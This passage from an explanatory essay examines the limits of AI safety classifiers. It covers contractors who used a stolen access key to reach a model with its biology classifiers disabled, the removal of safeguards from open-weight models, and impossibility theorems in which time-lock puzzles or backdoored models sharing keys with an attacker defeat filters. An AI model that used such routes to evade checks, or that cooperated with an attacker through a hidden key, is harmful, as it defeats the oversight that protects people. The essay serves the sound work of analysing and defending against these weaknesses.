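The August report describes a second incident on the same platforms. A few contractors exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these models included Claude Mythos Preview without its blocking biology classifiers. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) argues that if someone claimed to have got past the classifiers, there would be a good chance they had gone around them without a jailbreak. Two incidents can't establish how common such routes are, but neither the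 contractors' ordinary access nor the stolen key required a jailbreak.

Tests that attack a classifier can't find a route on which it doesn't run, but an operator can find one by counting requests and blocks separately for each route. The counting would have to continue even when a flag turns off the classifier. At the 0.05% flag rate that Anthropic measured on ordinary traffic in December 2025, 133 million exchanges would have produced about 66,500 blocks. Contractors' conversations may differ from ordinary ones, but zero blocks should still attract attention. The operator could also regularly send each route a test request that the classifier should always block.

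A check that runs on every request can also miss harms that its policy doesn't list. Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, for example, aren't meant to detect cheating in games, theft from cryptocurrency wallets or fraud that involves no malware. Anthropic uses separate classifiers for some topics outside their scope and doesn't consider others harmful.

### Models that anyone can run

The contractors' traffic went through Anthropic's servers, so the company could restore the classifiers once it noticed. But anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model. A guard model such as Llama Guard is a separate download, and activation probes, refusal gates and thresholds are part of the software that runs the model. Whoever controls that software can leave out all of these checks.

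Refusal training is harder to leave out than a separate check because it is part of the weights. But a person who has the weights can still weaken the model's refusals by training it further.

The same freedom helped Hugging Face when it used GLM-5.2 on its own computers to analyse an attack, after hosted models had refused. It also means a developer can't fix a weakness in copies that people have already downloaded. Anthropic could install a new classifier for every user of Fable 5 after the Amazon report because they all depended on servers that ran the company's safeguards.

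Closed models can contribute to the problem through distillation. Anthropic warns that a competitor could use Fable 5's answers to train a model with nearly the same abilities and release it without safeguards.

Rules on actions hold up better when the owner of the affected system enforces them. If a bank limits transfers to 5,000 dollars a day, the limit applies to every program that requests a transfer, including an agent whose model has no safeguards. Such rules can protect an account or a database, but they can't stop someone from reading instructions on their own computer.

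### What the impossibility theorems prove

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, no general method can provide a filter that works regardless of how the main model behaves. This limit applies even if the operator runs the check on every request.

The filter's operator doesn't trust the main model. The operator can train the filter by sending the model prompts and studying the answers, but the filter can't use the model's weights or activations when it screens a request. The filter must also run much faster than the model and let nearly all harmless prompts through.

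The main theorem starts with any source of harmless prompts that is varied enough. It states that there is a model, and a source of prompts that make this model produce harmful answers, such that no filter of this kind can tell prompts from the two sources apart. In other words, the filter blocks both at almost the same rate. If its false positive rate on the harmless source is $f$ and the difference between the two rates is at most $\varepsilon$, then on the harmful source

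$$\text{miss rate} \geq 1 - f - \varepsilon$$

With a false positive rate of 0.5% and a negligible $\varepsilon$, the filter would miss about 99.5% of these harmful prompts. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, because the share of harmless prompts it flagged would rise about as much as the share of harmful prompts it caught.

The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. The version that Ball and colleagues use asks for

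$$r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

where $n$ is the product of two secret prime numbers and "mod $n$" means the remainder after division by $n$. Someone who doesn't know the primes has to square $r$, take the remainder, and repeat this $t$ times in sequence. Extra computers don't help, because each step needs the result of the one before.

With $n = 77$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$, squaring $r$ ten times modulo $n$ gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. A person who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can instead compute $(7-1)(11-1) = 60$, find that $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and get the answer from $2^4 = 16$. With very large primes and a large $t$, the person who sets the puzzle finishes quickly, while everyone else needs a long and predictable amount of time.

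In the theorem, the puzzle hides a harmful instruction. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle but the filter doesn't, so the filter can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. Nobody has proved that such puzzles are secure, so the proof assumes that no one can speed up the repeated squaring much without knowing the primes. Ball and colleagues say that puzzles based on other mathematical problems might also work.

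They prove further results with different assumptions:

| What the operator tries | Filters that fail | What the proof assumes | What is special about the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking prompts | Those much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles | It solves the puzzle and follows the instruction |
| Blocking prompts | Any efficient filter | One-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse | It shares a secret key with the attacker |
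| Blocking prompts | Any efficient filter | Public-key encryption | It holds a private key, and the attacker uses the matching public key |
| Blocking answers | Any efficient filter, even one that runs for longer than the model | Time-lock puzzles | Its answers cause harm that no efficient filter can recognise |
| Rewriting prompts | Efficient filters that make only certain kinds of edit | A hidden watermark that survives those edits | It finds the instruction despite the edits |

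"Efficient" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which allows far more computation than any real filter uses. The results with keys are therefore stronger in this respect, but they apply only if the model cooperates with the attacker, as it might if someone had tampered with its training.

### How far the theorems apply

All five results show that a model with the weakness can exist. They don't show that any deployed model has it, and they give no miss rate for the classifiers that companies use today. Ball and colleagues accept that their models are contrived but argue that contrived weaknesses have mattered before, citing a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform. Experts had regarded that type of flaw as a theoretical curiosity until someone used it to steal more than 60 million dollars.

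The comparison is a fair warning against claims that a filter will work for every possible model, but it doesn't make the weakness likely in a particular one. The flaw in Ethereum was already in programs people were using, whereas these proofs construct a model to have the flaw. An operator that trained its own model has less reason to worry about a secret key than one that installed a model from a source it doesn't trust.

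The theorem about answers is also limited to harm that appears only when someone acts on the answer. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complicated business plan that saves money by quietly excluding certain customers. They point out that filtering answers is simple when the harm is easy to recognise in the text. A chemist can recognise a usable recipe for a nerve agent by reading it, and a well-trained classifier may be able to do so too. The theorem about prompts doesn't rule out catching such a recipe in the answer, which is a good argument for a check that continues while the model writes.

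Glukhov and colleagues had earlier reached a similar conclusion without cryptography. In *LLM Censorship* (2023), they argued that whether a model's output has a forbidden meaning can be undecidable, meaning that no program can answer correctly in every case. This is because models can follow instructions to transform text and can write programs, and no general method can determine what every program will do. They also argued that a knowledgeable person could combine several permitted answers into a forbidden one, so a filter that judged each answer correctly could still fail.

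Undecidability rules out a perfect filter, but it doesn't show that a filter has to fail often. No program can tell for every other program whether it will ever stop, but it's easy to see that one that only prints "hello" once will stop. A filter can also block whatever it can't interpret and accept more false alarms. The argument about combined answers matters more in practice. It gives another reason to monitor many requests together, although even that can't detect pieces someone gathers from different services.

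### Whether checks inside the model escape

The main theorem assumes that the filter can't do as much computation as the model. A check that reads the model's activations doesn't have to repeat that computation. If the model solves a puzzle and finds a harmful instruction, the solution has to influence its later activations, and a probe might detect it there. The proof therefore doesn't cover activation probes or refusals that the model writes itself.

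This is the basis for the claim by Ball and colleagues that intelligence can't be separated from judgment. Their theorems support only the narrower claim that a filter outside the model can't guarantee safety for every model. They don't prove that a check inside the model would succeed. The activations might hold the information in a form that a simple probe can't read, or someone might have tampered with the model to hide it. Kramár and colleagues found that Google's probes gave little protection against attackers who adapted to them.

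A separate check can also run too early. A probe that reads only the prompt's last token finishes before the model has written anything, so it may miss a meaning that the model works out during a long chain of reasoning. A probe that scores every token, as Anthropic's does, has a better chance of catching it.

Another option is to use a separate judge with as much computing power as the main model. The theorem based on time-lock puzzles doesn't apply to such a judge, though the ones based on keys still do. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone who had a judge that capable and trustworthy would use the untrusted model at all. One reason is to save compute, since a cascade runs the judge only on suspicious cases. But the first stage of a cascade is much faster than the main model. If it also works from the text alone, the time-lock theorem applies to it, and whatever it misses never reaches the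 judge. That proof doesn't apply to a first stage that reads activations, like the probe in Anthropic's production system.

The theorems don't apply to a fixed rule that checks a plain fact, such as whether a payment exceeds a limit, because a hidden instruction can't change the result.
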